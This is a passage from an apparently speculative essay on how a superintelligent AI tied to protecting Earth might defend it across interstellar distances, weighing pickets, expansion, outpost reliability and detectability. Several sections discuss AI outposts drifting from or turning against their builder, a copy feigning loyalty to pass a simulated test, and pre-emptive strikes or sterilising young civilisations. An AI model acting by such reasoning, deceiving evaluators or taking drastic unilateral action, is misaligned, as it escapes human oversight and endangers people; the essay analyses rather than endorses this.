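If a swarm takes a century to build, lasers at home can protect Earth from all of the roughly two thousand stars within 50 light years. For stars further away, the beams arrive after the weapon has started firing. If the guardian sends interceptors at half the speed of light instead, the round trip for a star at distance *R* takes 3*R*/*c*, and the safe distance drops to 33 light years.

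Beyond that distance the station has to act on its own authority. An armed picket already in orbit round the rival's star can strike in the first year, when there may be only a handful of collectors and a few machines making more. This takes a tiny fraction of the force needed to destroy the finished weapon. It is the strongest argument for armed pickets, and it favours placing them at stars. A shell of interceptors in empty space would be a poor use of resources, because a rival could send a thousand projectiles past a single station while the others were light years away, whereas defences gathered at home would all be close enough to act against them.

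An armed picket works only against a rival who arrives later or develops slowly nearby. It can't do much about a civilisation that already controls its star, and might only provoke it. The number of pickets depends heavily on *T* and on the range of the rival's mirrors. The AI would need fewer than twenty thousand if mirrors could focus a beam on Earth only from stars within 100 light years, but about a hundred billion if they could do so from any star in the Galaxy.

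### What it costs to wait

The guardian might prefer to stay at home until it sees a rival expanding, and then expand too. This sounds prudent, but it gives the rival a long head start. Suppose the rival starts from a point at distance *D* and spreads in all directions at speed *b*. Home sees nothing until the light arrives, *D*/*c* later. By then the rival's sphere has a radius of *bD*, and the gap between its edge and home is only (1 − *b*)*D*. If home now expands at the same speed, each side covers half of the gap before they meet. At that moment

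home's radius = (1 − *b*)*D*/2, and the rival's radius = (1 + *b*)*D*/2.

At half the speed of light, the rival's radius is three times home's, so its sphere has 27 times the volume. At 90% of the speed of light, its radius is 19 times home's and its volume is about 6,900 times as large.

The calculation is a simple version of one by Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, which covers distances so large that the expansion of the universe matters. Olson assumes that both sides have the same top speed, that whoever reaches a place first owns all of it, and that they neither share nor fight. Once they meet, the boundary between them is a hyperboloid curving round the latecomer, which can still expand on the side away from its rival. For a rival first seen three billion light years away, Olson's formula gives the latecomer about 35% of the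 volume it would have had alone if both expand at half the speed of light, 6% at 0.9 of light speed and 0.6% at 0.99. A higher speed helps the latecomer only up to about three-quarters of the speed of light in this case, because above that the rival's longer head start outweighs the gain. If the latecomer sees two such rivals at right angles to each other in the sky, they will enclose it completely at any speed above 76% of the speed of light.

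These figures assume that the rival's activity is visible from the first day. In an earlier model, Olson (*Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, 2015) distinguished the wave of probes, which is invisible from afar, from the large engineering works that follow some time later. If a rival a million light years away expands at 0.9 of the speed of light and does nothing noticeable for the first 111,000 years, its probes reach home before any sign of it does. The 111,000 years comes from the warning formula with *R* set to a million light years.

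A guardian mind doesn't want territory for its own sake, so being outgrown matters to it only if that endangers home. Under Olson's assumptions, home stays safe because the guardian got there first and nobody fights. In the earlier model, any occupied region is safe too, because technology soon reaches a ceiling and no far more advanced species can turn up later to take it. Waiting becomes dangerous only if the rival is willing to attack and the result depends on how many resources each side has. If a defender can stop an attack with a hundredth of the attacker's resources, for example, waiting is safe only against rivals slower than about 65% of the speed of light, because they will have less than a hundred times the guardian's resources when they meet.

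### Surface against volume

Geometry seems to favour a large defended region, since a sphere's volume grows faster than its surface. Berezin (2019) relies on this in *Solving the Fermi paradox without assumptions*. In his model, the members of a civilisation steal from one another whenever the loot is worth more than the fight, so each wants to make its property hard to attack. The effort needed to guard a region grows with its surface, and the value inside grows with its volume. Doubling the radius quadruples the effort and multiplies the value by eight, so everyone does best by packing all their property into one ball. Berezin concludes that the ball eventually collapses into a black hole, and that this is why we see no large civilisations. He excludes civilisations that consist of a single agent, so his conclusion doesn't cover an AI that has the home system to itself.

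A paperclip maker that doubles the radius of its territory has four times as much boundary to guard and eight times as much to protect. The same geometry could apply to an AI that values only Earth, but a larger perimeter would still contain only one planet it cares about. Doubling the radius would take four times as much defence without adding anything to protect, so it would be worthwhile only if it lowered the risk to Earth by enough.

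Captured resources do grow with volume, however. Let guarding each square light year of surface take *s* units of resources, and let each cubic light year supply *ρ* units. The perimeter supports itself when

(4/3)*πR*³*ρ* > 4*πR*²*s*, or *R* > 3*s*/*ρ*.

If guarding each square light year of border takes the resources of one star, the break-even radius is 750 light years. A smaller territory uses more than it supplies, and the home system has to make up the difference. Beyond 750 light years, each extension supplies more than it takes to guard, so a lack of resources never forces the AI to stop. Pickets that only keep watch have no break-even radius, because they take nothing from their surroundings and every extra light year uses more resources.

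The surface rule holds only if the fighting takes place at the surface, which is doubtful between the stars. A beam of light would pass straight through the boundary. A solid attacker can concentrate everything on one spot, while help from the centre can't leave until the alarm arrives. At a distance of 750 light years, the alarm takes 750 years and help travelling at half the speed of light takes another 1,500, for a total of 2,250 years. Outlying systems would therefore have to be able to defend themselves. The resources needed for defence would then grow with the number of systems, and so with volume, which removes the advantage of size.

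### Whether attack or defence wins between stars

How far out a defence would have to reach depends largely on how many units of attack one unit of defence can stop. Nobody has measured this ratio, and the published arguments about it conflict.

The philosopher Phil Torres argued in the journal *Futures* in 2018, and more briefly in Nautilus, that settling space would probably end in catastrophic war. Torres assumes there are no advanced aliens, so the rivals are humanity's own descendants, who drift apart in body, mind and culture until they can no longer read each other's intentions. Each arms itself in case the others attack, and the others see the weapons as a threat. On Earth a government can break this spiral, but no government can police places so distant that a reply to a message takes decades. A ship leaving for Gliese 581 d in 2018 at a quarter of the speed of light would arrive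 around 2098, and Earth would hear about it around 2118. Torres thinks deterrence fails too, because with billions of possible culprits, a victim may not know whom to punish. Defensive weapons have often lagged behind offensive ones, and even a short lag could be fatal against a weapon that can wipe out a civilisation. Even a peaceful neighbour would then have a reason to strike first. *Colder Wars*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, goes further and calls pre-emptive strikes in space "nigh-guaranteed".

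In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018), Danaher sets out Torres's argument and finds that its premises support only a modest conclusion. If peace requires a common authority and distance makes one impossible, we can't rule out war, but that doesn't make war likely. He suspects that isolation makes war less likely, because colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight over. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, makes a similar point about South America, where barriers such as the Amazon may have kept the peace by removing states' reasons to fight as well as their means.

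The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Torres in the same journal with *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He thinks defenders would have an advantage of orders of magnitude in reconnaissance, supply and the ability to concentrate their forces. A desperate defender could also destroy everything worth stealing except the star itself. Ćirković argues that plunder makes no sense while billions of stars have no owner. Torres imagines weapons that could destroy whole galaxies, but Ćirković calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take 6 × 10<sup>50</sup> joules, as much as converting more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy. He makes an exception for a huge gap in technology, which he considers possible between humans and aliens but very unlikely between two branches of humanity.

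For an AI that guards a planet, that exception covers the main danger, since its most worrying rivals are old and alien. Ćirković's other points explain why nobody would cross interstellar space to plunder Earth, but a rival that fears the guardian doesn't need to want anything from the planet. Destroying what an attacker came to take is also no use to a defender whose only purpose is to keep it intact. Ćirković gives a reason to leave Earth when he says that, if Torres were right about the weapons, an Earth-bound humanity would be an easy target for any faction that had spread through space.

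Millidge's essay, *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025), is the most detailed recent analysis. He imagines a war between two galaxies 2.5 million light years apart, each wholly controlled by a mature civilisation, with roughly equal resources and no new physics. The attacker can use lasers, fast projectiles or invasion ships. Millidge concludes that the attacker would have to use far more mass and energy than the defender, would almost never wipe the defender out, and would lose more than it could gain by settling the ruins. He warns that he isn't a physicist and could be wrong on particular points. He also allows that some attackers might be driven by hatred, and that a first strike might defeat a young or careless defender using few resources.

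The defender in a war like that survives mainly by moving unpredictably. Suppose it lives in billions of habitats that change course at random by up to 10 kilometres a second. An attacker in the other galaxy sees a habitat where it was 2.5 million years ago and fires a beam that takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. By then the habitat could be anywhere within about 170 light years of where the attacker saw it. The beams will hit a few habitats, but losing a few out of billions will hardly affect the civilisation.

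Earth can't do this, and shifting its position within its orbit wouldn't help much. A rival using a star's whole output could sweep its beam around the entire orbit without knowing where Earth was, and the average intensity would still be more than twenty thousand times that of sunlight. Stopping projectiles and invaders may well take fewer resources than sending them, as Millidge argues, but his result applies to a civilisation that can survive losing parts of itself. A guardian could keep nearly all its machines, and so win the war by his standards, but still fail because it lost Earth.

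How far out a defence would have to reach depends heavily on what the AI is tied to. An AI that protects particular people, or the human species, could scatter them in moving habitats and might then need no perimeter at all. Only an AI tied to a place has to defend a target whose position everyone knows. The more literally its makers wrote "Earth" into its goal, the further out it may have to go.

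### When the defence is small, large or without limit

A small defence is enough if attackers are slow or have to brake, if their launches are visible from home, and if building a planet-killing laser takes centuries. Under those assumptions, the AI needs good telescopes, strong defences around the Sun and perhaps a few hundred pickets within ten light years. A small defence is also enough if the AI's goal covers only the next few thousand years.

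If fast projectiles can't be detected from home as they approach, the defence needs millions of lookout stations. If a rival could turn any star in the Galaxy into a weapon within decades, the defence needs an armed station at every star, a hundred billion in all. These stations need not use the stars they watch, so the defence could span the Galaxy while using little of its resources, unlike the empire of a paperclip maker.

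The defence has no outer limit if resources decide wars and attack and defence are fairly evenly matched. Under the rule in *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, the guardian must then hold a fixed share of all the resources an attacker could use. The further ahead it plans, the more stars an attack could come from, and the more it must hold. Occupying the nearest systems is therefore not enough.

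A defence would also have to reach much further if some weapon worked from any distance. Forethought, a research group, accepts that defence may win between stars, but notes that this wouldn't protect anyone from a neighbour who destroyed space itself. Some physicists think empty space might not be in its most stable state. If so, a sufficiently powerful machine might make it collapse into a more stable one, and a bubble of destruction would spread out at the speed of light. Shields wouldn't stop it, and lookouts could give no warning. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that a mature technology could do this deliberately. It proposes that every probe leaving the Solar System carry a "nightwatchman", an AI strong enough to prevent such crimes wherever the probe settles, because punishment from the next galaxy would come millions of years too late. A guardian of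 Earth that took the danger seriously would want a nightwatchman at every star, including those that no human ever visits.

Even this defence would have an outer limit, but only because the universe is expanding. Nothing that sets out now from more than about 17 billion light years away can ever reach Earth. That distance shrinks over time, and the AI's machines need time to get into position. If they travel at a fraction *b* of the speed of light, they can make a difference only within *b*/(1 + *b*) of the 17 billion light years. If they went further, they would arrive too late to stop anything that had already left for Earth, and anything that left after they arrived could never reach it. For machines that travel close to the speed of light, the useful range is just over 8 billion light years, which contains about five billion galaxies.

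## Whether distant outposts would keep serving the home goal

An AI that defended Earth across billions of light years would have to build and arm a huge number of outposts that it could never supervise. These outposts would know exactly where Earth is and might have weapons good enough to threaten it. Hostile strangers may not exist, and if they do, they may never take an interest in Earth. The main objection to defending home from far away is therefore that an AI that cares only about home could have more to fear from its own outposts than from strangers.

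### Why an outpost has to decide alone

A station 1,000 light years away waits 2,000 years for an answer from home. If it sees a young civilisation building something that could be a power plant or a weapon, it can't ask home what to do in time. The guardian could give it fixed rules before it leaves, but a rival that worked out the rules could stay just within them, for example by keeping its collectors slightly smaller than the size that triggers an attack. A more capable station could recognise this tactic, but only because it can make plans that its builder didn't foresee.

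The delay also makes mistakes hard to correct. If the station turns against Earth, the guardian learns of it 1,000 years later, and interceptors travelling at half the speed of light take another 2,000 years to arrive, so the station can act unopposed for 3,000 years. If a planet-killing laser takes a century to build, the guardian can stop the work in time only within 50 light years, the same limit as for a rival. Beyond that distance, it would need other outposts to watch the first ones, and it would have to trust those too.

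A distant station that still shares its builder's goal might go to war with it because the two have different information. From 1,000 light years away, the station sees Earth as it was 1,000 years ago. If it receives strange orders, it may not be able to tell whether the AI at home has good reasons for them or has been captured by a rival. A station that aims to protect Earth, and not simply to obey, would have to consider attacking the AI that built it.

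### Copying errors

In 1983 Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that no wise civilisation would build self-replicating probes, because a mutation might lead the probes to destroy the homeworld or turn all the matter in the Galaxy into more probes. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, notes that the physicist Frank Tipler had already suggested designing the machines so that a faulty copy never starts working. Wiley thinks a simple checksum, a short number calculated from the instructions that changes if they do, might be enough. With a checksum of 256 binary digits, a random error has about a one in 10<sup>77</sup> chance of passing unnoticed.

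Wiley also compares the probes to human cells. Filling the Galaxy takes about a hundred billion replications, one for each star. A human body goes through about 10<sup>16</sup> cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many. If probes were only as good as cells at suppressing rogue copies, the risk of a rogue probe arising during the whole project would be about 1/100,000 of one person's risk of cancer. Around 40% of Americans develop cancer at some point, so the risk would be about four in a million.

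But this estimate counts only the first wave of probes, and a guardian has to keep its stations working. Rebuilding each of the hundred billion probes every 10,000 years for a billion years would take 100,000 times as many replications and raise the risk to that of one person getting cancer. For a shell of 400 pickets rebuilt equally often, the risk would be less than two in a billion. Wiley expects careful engineering to do far better than cells, which evolved without foresight, but a small defence would still be much safer than a large one.

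Checksums protect the instructions, but not necessarily the machinery that reads them or does the checking. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) points out that cells with damage they can't repair often destroy themselves, but that this sometimes fails, which can lead to cancer. If a probe's ability to recognise its own kind is linked to the way it consumes resources, a single mutation might affect both. Small changes could also build up over many generations if designers let probes accept copies that differ slightly from themselves.

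Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argues that error correction can't keep self-replicating probes working indefinitely. In any such system whose parts have limited accuracy, he says, errors can cause more errors until the machines stop working. He concludes that, with finite resources and lifespans, even the best design eventually fails this way, leaving each civilisation with only a small sphere of probes around it. For a home-tied AI, this failure would be fairly harmless because the broken probes wouldn't attack anyone, but it would limit how far out the AI could maintain a perimeter.

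*Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) disputes the idea of an error catastrophe. It proposes several layers of error correction and a cap on the number of generations, like the limit on how often human cells can divide. If each probe makes two new ones, 37 generations would produce enough for every star in the Galaxy. But a strict cap would also stop the stations from replacing themselves when they wore out.

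Some of the other replies are less reassuring for a guardian than for an explorer. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that mutant probes might prey on the normal ones and slow exploration. Wiley and *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (2013) both argue in response that the predators would travel no faster than their prey and so would struggle to catch it. But Earth can't move out of the way, so mutants that never caught the probes at the frontier could still turn round and attack it.

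Olson, citing Wiley, says in passing that vulnerability to random mutation "seems to present no fundamental barrier". This is plausible for errors in stored instructions, but a station could also change for other reasons.

### Adapting to a new home

Walton argues in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* that an AI can't spread across space and stay the same. He is responding to Martin Rees and Mario Livio, who suggested in *Scientific American* in 2024 that machines might escape natural selection and have no urge to expand. To stay the same, Walton argues, an AI would need to keep the same information and goals everywhere, but its distant parts would learn different things at different times because nothing travels faster than light. They would also have to build copies from local materials and energy, and so adjust to each place. He concludes that an AI determined not to evolve "would therefore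 have to be completely non-expansionist".

Walton expects AIs to expand and diversify, and finds it contrived to suppose that an AI would kill its makers and then not spread at all. But his own argument gives an AI whose goal is tied to home a reason to stay there, because expansion would put the goal it wants to preserve at risk.

The argument is stronger for information than for goals. Two stations can use different metals and know different facts while both aiming to protect Earth. If an AI stored its goal separately from everything it learned, it could protect the goal with backups and error correction while the rest of the system adapted. Developers don't know how to build current AI systems this way, so further learning could change whatever goals these systems have. A superintelligence might find a way to keep its goal separate from what it learns, and its confidence in its outposts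 would depend largely on whether it had.

Natural selection would add to the problem if the outposts could replicate. A station that spends resources on protecting Earth has less left for making copies. Suppose one station in a hundred billion neglects Earth and leaves 1% more descendants per generation than the others. After about 2,500 generations, its descendants would make up half of all stations. At 10,000 years per generation, this takes 25 million years, a short time for a guardian that plans to protect Earth for billions of years. The loyal stations could prevent this by destroying disloyal ones early, but only if they detected them in time.

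To handle a problem its builder hadn't foreseen, an outpost might also create helpers, copy human minds or let people settle nearby, and any of these minds could come to care more about their new home than about Earth. Wiley proposes that we dismiss a fear about intelligent probes going rogue if we can't imagine the same thing happening to a group of wise and brilliant humans exploring the galaxy. This test works well against the fear of a mindless plague of machines, but it doesn't rule out an outpost losing interest in Earth, because we can easily imagine wise humans losing interest in a planet their ancestors left ten thousand years earlier.

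A rival could also capture a station and learn how it works, where Earth is and perhaps how to send convincing false reports home. If all the stations were identical, a trick that worked on one would work on all of them. Stone (2025) warns in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that a civilisation optimised for one thing everywhere could be very vulnerable to a particular threat, such as an advanced computer virus. Making the stations different would limit the damage, but the guardian would then have to check many designs instead of one.

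### "Protect this planet" and "protect Earth"

A perfect copy can be a threat if its goal is indexical, meaning that what the goal refers to depends on where the copy is. Suppose a guardian sends an exact copy of itself to run an armed station orbiting a planet 12 light years away. The goal "protect Earth" refers to Earth wherever the copy is, so a copy with that goal would use its weapons to defend Earth and would sacrifice the planet below it if that made Earth safer.

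If the goal is "protect this planet", the copy reserves its weapons for defending its new planet. It lets a rival pass on the way to Earth unless stopping the rival would help the new planet. It may also have a reason to strike first against a powerful armed AI 12 light years away that has no goal of protecting the new planet. If the copies likewise made further copies, the roughly two thousand stars within 50 light years could each end up with a guardian that is wary of the others.

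The original wants its own planet protected and can foresee that a copy elsewhere would protect a different one. Before the launch, it should therefore replace "this planet" in the copy's goal with a term that refers to Earth from anywhere. In the earlier notation, the original holds the goal *U*(*h*, *c*) but should give the copy a goal *U*(*h*) with the original's location already filled in.

To keep distant outposts serving its home goal, the AI has to know what that goal is and be able to edit it. An AI that has never left Earth might not know whether its goal refers to Earth or to whatever planet it is on. It could run a copy of itself in a simulation of another planetary system and see which planet the copy protects. But if the copy realised it was being tested, it might pretend to care about Earth to get sent out.

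The copy would also have to recognise Earth after a long absence. The Sun moves at roughly 20 kilometres a second relative to its neighbours, which adds up to almost 70 light years in a million years. A station that restarted after a long shutdown and relied on an old star map could mistake another planet for Earth.

### More outposts, more places for an accident

Outposts could endanger home even if none wanted to harm it. Stone's post lists disasters that might destroy a galactic civilisation, including the collapse of empty space. Stone argues that even if each star system is very unlikely to cause one, a civilisation with enough systems and time would almost certainly suffer one eventually. Stone calls for a ban on interstellar travel until someone has worked out how to govern a galaxy.

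The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the post in June 2025, called this a systematic way in which settling space increases risk. Some disasters could destroy every settlement at once, and no settlement could defend itself against them. Each new settlement is another place where such a disaster could begin. If a civilisation occupied a hundred billion systems, each would have to keep its own risk of starting one to one in 10<sup>13</sup> per century to hold the total to about 1%.

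Ord illustrated the trade-off with a simple model. Each century, every planet has a chance *p* of destroying its own civilisation and a chance *q* of destroying civilisation everywhere. If at least one planet survives, its people can resettle the others. With *n* planets and a small *nq*, the risk of losing everything in a given century is approximately

*p*<sup>*n*</sup> + *nq*.

With *p* at 10% and *q* at one in a million, a single planet faces a risk of about 10% a century. The risk is lowest with six planets, at about seven in a million. After that, each new planet adds more risk than it removes, and with a million planets the risk reaches 63% (the approximation no longer works at that size). Ord called the model overly simple and its numbers arbitrary.

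The model fits an AI that guards the human species, but not one that guards Earth, which no other planet can replace. Earth faces its own 10% risk, *p*, however many other planets are settled, and each of those *n* planets adds a risk *q*. The total risk to Earth is approximately *p* + *nq*, which is lowest when no other planets are settled. Outposts are worthwhile for an AI that guards Earth only if they reduce *p*.

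This is a problem for the "nightwatchman" that Forethought wants to send with every probe. An AI strong enough to stop anyone at its star from making empty space collapse might well be able to do it itself. Ord's suggestions mostly take dangerous abilities away from the settlements. Some settlements could contain only machines that collect energy, while others could hold people living simply or in virtual worlds, with no means of affecting anything outside. He also thought humanity would want to bind its settlements to a common constitution that forbids them from attacking one another or preparing advanced weapons.

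Ord doubted that a larger population raises the risk in the same way as more settlements, because a well-governed star system can restrain its most reckless citizens. He thought the number of independently governed systems might matter more. On that view, a thousand stations add much less danger if they all reliably follow the same rules than if each sets its own. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, was more optimistic than Stone. He expected colonisation to be slow enough for very capable AIs to find solutions first, such as sending AI monitors with the settlers. But an AI with goals tied to home would have to trust the monitors as well.

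### The case for a compact civilisation

*Against the Empire* (Ćirković, 2008) gives other reasons why an advanced civilisation might stay small. Ćirković contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads among the stars without limit, with a "city-state", which stays in its own planetary system and perhaps a few nearby ones and tries to use its resources as efficiently as possible. Delays, limited bandwidth and noise make a civilisation less efficient once it grows beyond a certain size. He also thinks that machines would no longer have the biological motives that drove humans to expand, and that conquering inhabited places would take far more resources than settling empty ones. His *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) compares the city-state with Haqq-Misra and Baum's proposal that large-scale interstellar expansion may be unsustainable, so that civilisations expand very slowly if at all.

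None of this relies on outposts changing their goals, but one of Ćirković's political arguments comes close. He suggests that an empire is easier to subvert than a city-state, because someone could turn its large military and colonising forces against its own citizens. Earth's guardian would face a similar danger from any force strong enough to defeat a distant rival. The ancient Greek cities he admires also had trouble with their outposts. Corinth, for example, went to war with its colony Corcyra in the 430s BC.

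Ćirković expects a city-state to monitor the Galaxy around it with "big eyes" and "big ears" and a network of tiny probes, much as Greek cities kept agents and scouts abroad. This is close to a defence that relies on pickets that keep watch. But he defines an advanced civilisation as already immune to most threats to its existence, and those threats are the main reason a guardian might want more than scouts. His paper supports the idea that an advanced AI could have little to gain from an empire apart from security, but it doesn't show that home would be safe without one.

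### When an outpost is worth sending

An AI that cares only about Earth's safety should send an outpost only if

outside risk removed > risk added.

One outpost adds a risk of roughly *q* × *h*, where *q* is now the chance that the outpost turns against Earth and *h* is the chance that it then destroys Earth. How much freedom the guardian gives the outpost affects both sides of the inequality. The table uses invented numbers for three kinds of outpost, each with a one in 1,000 chance of turning against Earth.

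| What the outpost can do | Outside risk removed | Chance of success if it turns (*h*) | Risk added | Worth sending? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only watch and report | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | Yes |
| Attack, but not copy itself | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | No |
| Use its star and copy itself | 1 in 100,000 | Almost certain | 1 in 1,000 | No |

In this example, the watching station removes the least outside risk but is the only one worth sending. An armed station would also be worth sending if its chance of turning were below one in 10,000, and a self-replicating one if its chance were below one in 100,000. A watching station could still do harm by sending a false report that provoked a war, but home could compare its reports with those from other stations before acting.

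Outposts might also attract hostile attention, perhaps from compact civilisations that try to contain any neighbour building an empire. Ćirković takes this possibility from Parkinson.

How the risk grows with the number of outposts depends on whether they fail separately or together. Suppose a thousand armed stations like the one in the table together remove a 1% risk. If each might turn against Earth independently of the others, they add a risk of about 9.5%, so the guardian should send none. But if they are identical and can turn only because of a shared flaw, the chance that all of them turn is 1 in 1,000. A thousand turning at once would almost certainly destroy Earth, so they add a risk of 0.1%, a tenth of the risk they remove.

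When stations share a flaw, the inequality can give different results for one station and for many. A single station adds ten times as much risk as it removes, and the risk removed matches the risk added only at about a hundred stations. A guardian that judged each station on its own would never send the first one, even though a thousand would make Earth safer. An AI that relied on identical copies could therefore face a choice between staying home and building a large defence, with little reason to build anything in between.

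Keeping outposts from replicating would remove the problem of natural selection, but it would limit how far they could go. A machine that travels at a tenth of the speed of light and lasts 10,000 years would wear out 1,000 light years from home. To last longer, it would have to repair itself, and *Slingshot Dynamics* notes that probes capable of extensive self-repair might be close to being able to replicate. The guardian could keep the factories at home and send out replacements, but it would have to dispatch them thousands of years in advance.

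The guardian could also wait until it was better at making reliable copies. Hanson and colleagues estimate that another expanding civilisation is unlikely to arrive for millions of years, so ten thousand years of testing would usually add little danger. But if another AI from Earth had already escaped, the guardian might have to send armed machines in pursuit before knowing whether it could trust them.

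## What such an AI would look like from another star

An AI could spread far without becoming easy for astronomers to see, because telescopes detect the use of energy and a machine that only watches a star uses very little. The visibility objection depends on the assumption that an AI which spreads will be seen, which is reasonable if the AI wants the energy of every star it reaches. But a guardian might have stations all over the Galaxy and give off almost no heat. It might also never leave home and still make its own star look strange.

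### What telescopes could detect

Any machine that runs on starlight gives off that energy as heat. The physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out in 1960 that a large swarm of collectors around a star would therefore glow in the infrared. Astronomers call such a swarm a Dyson sphere, even when it covers only part of the star. The star would look dimmer, and its light might flicker as collectors crossed in front.

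A fortified home system might show none of this. Dust around a star also turns starlight into infrared, and astronomers call a dust disc extreme if it re-emits more than about 1% of the star's light. A guardian that used 1% of the Sun's output would have 200 billion times the power humanity uses now, and from a distance its system could look like an unusually dusty one. An AI that took its star apart to save the hydrogen would be easy to notice for the tens of millions of years the work lasted. After that, the system would be almost dark, because Earth needs so little of the Sun's light.

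Project Hephaistos, a search for Dyson spheres, has checked about five million stars within 300 parsecs (roughly 1,000 light years). In 2024 it reported seven candidates, all red dwarfs, with infrared amounting to about 7–17% of their total light. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, observed two of the seven with the James Webb Space Telescope and found that the infrared came from a distant galaxy about one arcsecond from each star in the sky. The original infrared data came from the WISE satellite, which blurs together anything within 6 to 12 arcseconds. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) cites an estimate that dusty galaxies are common enough to explain all seven candidates as chance alignments.

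New candidates keep appearing. *An unresolved extreme warm infrared excess toward a nearby low-mass star* (2026) describes one that passes every check on the WISE data, but the satellite can't separate the star from any hidden source almost directly behind it. Warm dust would also explain the excess.

The stellar searches exclude less than their size suggests. Zackrisson and colleagues call the project's earlier limits relatively weak except for spheres that cover most of the star. A complete sphere could also be missed, because its star would be absent from the visible-light catalogue the search relied on. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) calculates that the Webb telescope could detect complete spheres around red dwarfs and white dwarfs within about 100 parsecs, but someone would have to know where to point it. If an AI had occupied most of the systems around us and captured a large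 share of their light, the search should have found far more than seven odd stars, but a single fortified home would be much easier to miss.

Pickets would be harder still to find. Suppose an AI stationed one at each of the Galaxy's hundred billion stars, and each used a megawatt, which is generous for a telescope and a transmitter. Together they would use less power than Earth receives from the Sun. No survey of other stars could detect that, so the only practical place to look is our own Solar System, where one of the pickets ought to be. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* calls searches for such objects underdeveloped and suggests looking on the Moon, among the asteroids and in stable orbits. Astronomers haven't yet found most of the near-Earth asteroids under 100 metres across, so they could easily have missed a dormant station a few metres wide.

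Full occupation is the case astronomers can test best, because they can look for it in other galaxies. In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) modelled the stars, gas, dust and central black holes of 129 nearby galaxies. Adding Dyson spheres to the models didn't improve the match to the observed light for any of the galaxies. In a typical galaxy with little star formation and no bright central black hole, warm Dyson spheres could be capturing at most 0.3% of the starlight. The team concludes, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies contain Dyson spheres capturing a quarter of the starlight. An earlier search they describe found no completely enclosed galaxies among about three million, but it could have detected only enclosures barely warmer than empty space.

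These results are strong evidence against empires like a paperclip maker's but only weak evidence against a defensive territory. A sphere 750 light years in radius, the break-even size in the earlier perimeter example, would hold at most seven million stars. That is about 0.007% of a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, or about one-fortieth of the limit for a typical quiet galaxy. An AI that planned for the very long term might also prefer red dwarfs, which are numerous and burn slowly. Most of a galaxy's light comes from its brightest stars, so the AI could take over a great many red dwarfs before the galaxy looked much different.

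### Sleepers and quiet probes

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that advanced civilisations may already be widespread but asleep. They call this aestivation, after animals that sleep through hot weather. Erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is a constant of nature, so the same fuel supports more computing in a colder universe. Space is now about three degrees above absolute zero. In roughly 270 billion years it will have cooled to a hundred-millionth of a degree, and each joule will go about 300 million times as far. The theoretical gain eventually reaches 10<sup>30</sup>. A civilisation that wanted as much computing as possible would therefore spread early, secure its raw materials and wait. (Critics have objected to the thermodynamics and to the assumption that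 waiting costs so little.)

Few home-tied goals give an AI this reason to wait. Earth needs the same amount of sunlight however cold the universe gets, and an AI guarding it can't shut down while people need protecting. An AI tied to particular people might wait if it could run them as software and pause them, but it wouldn't need to expand to other stars to do so. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that, after the full cooling, the energy in Earth's mass alone would power more computing than burning the observable universe would today. They add in a footnote that civilisations with modest goals might be content to wait at home, though at some risk from others that expand.

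The arrangements for protecting the sleepers' resources fit a guardian much better. A sleeping civilisation could lose its territory to invaders, to young civilisations that arise inside it, or to members who wake early. Sandberg and colleagues therefore expect it to leave machines on guard, with spare copies in case some fail. If the number of copies grows slowly but without end, the system has some chance of lasting forever. The machines might also ban the launch of self-replicating probes for large-scale colonisation. An AI that cared only about Earth would want much the same machines and ban, whether or not anyone was asleep.

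*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* gives a different reason for spreading, which is to keep backups. Its author, Sergey Ivliev, imagines ten-kilogram probes travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light. One launch a year for 10,000 years would supply every star within 100 light years, and if each probe built two or three more, there could be up to a billion within a few million years. They would hibernate most of the time, use little energy and avoid living planets. Ivliev argues that a civilisation should send them if

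*pV* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance, over a billion years, of a local catastrophe that would destroy a civilisation with no backup, *V* is the value it places on surviving, and *c* is the cost of the probes. Since *c* is tiny, nearly any concern for the long term would justify the launch.

The inequality assumes that a backup removes the danger. This works for an AI that protects the human species, because it could send embryos or genetic records. It also works for an AI that protects particular people, if stored copies count as those people. An AI that protects Earth can't back up the planet, so sending a backup mission has no benefit that could outweigh even a tiny downside. The AI might still send quiet probes to keep watch, but an archive of Earth would be no use to it if the planet were lost.

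Ivliev takes the absence of any known artefact as evidence that no old civilisation within reach of us ever became able to send probes, and he doesn't think the Galaxy is full of quiet ones. This inference is only as strong as the searches for artefacts, which he considers inadequate.

### What a perimeter would do to young civilisations

A guardian with a perimeter has to decide what to do about life that develops inside it. The surest way to prevent a rival is to sterilise its planet early. Earth had nothing but microbes for most of its history, and anyone able to redirect a large asteroid could have kept it that way. Sandberg and colleagues point out that our existence shows Earth isn't inside the territory of a civilisation that prevented all others from emerging there.

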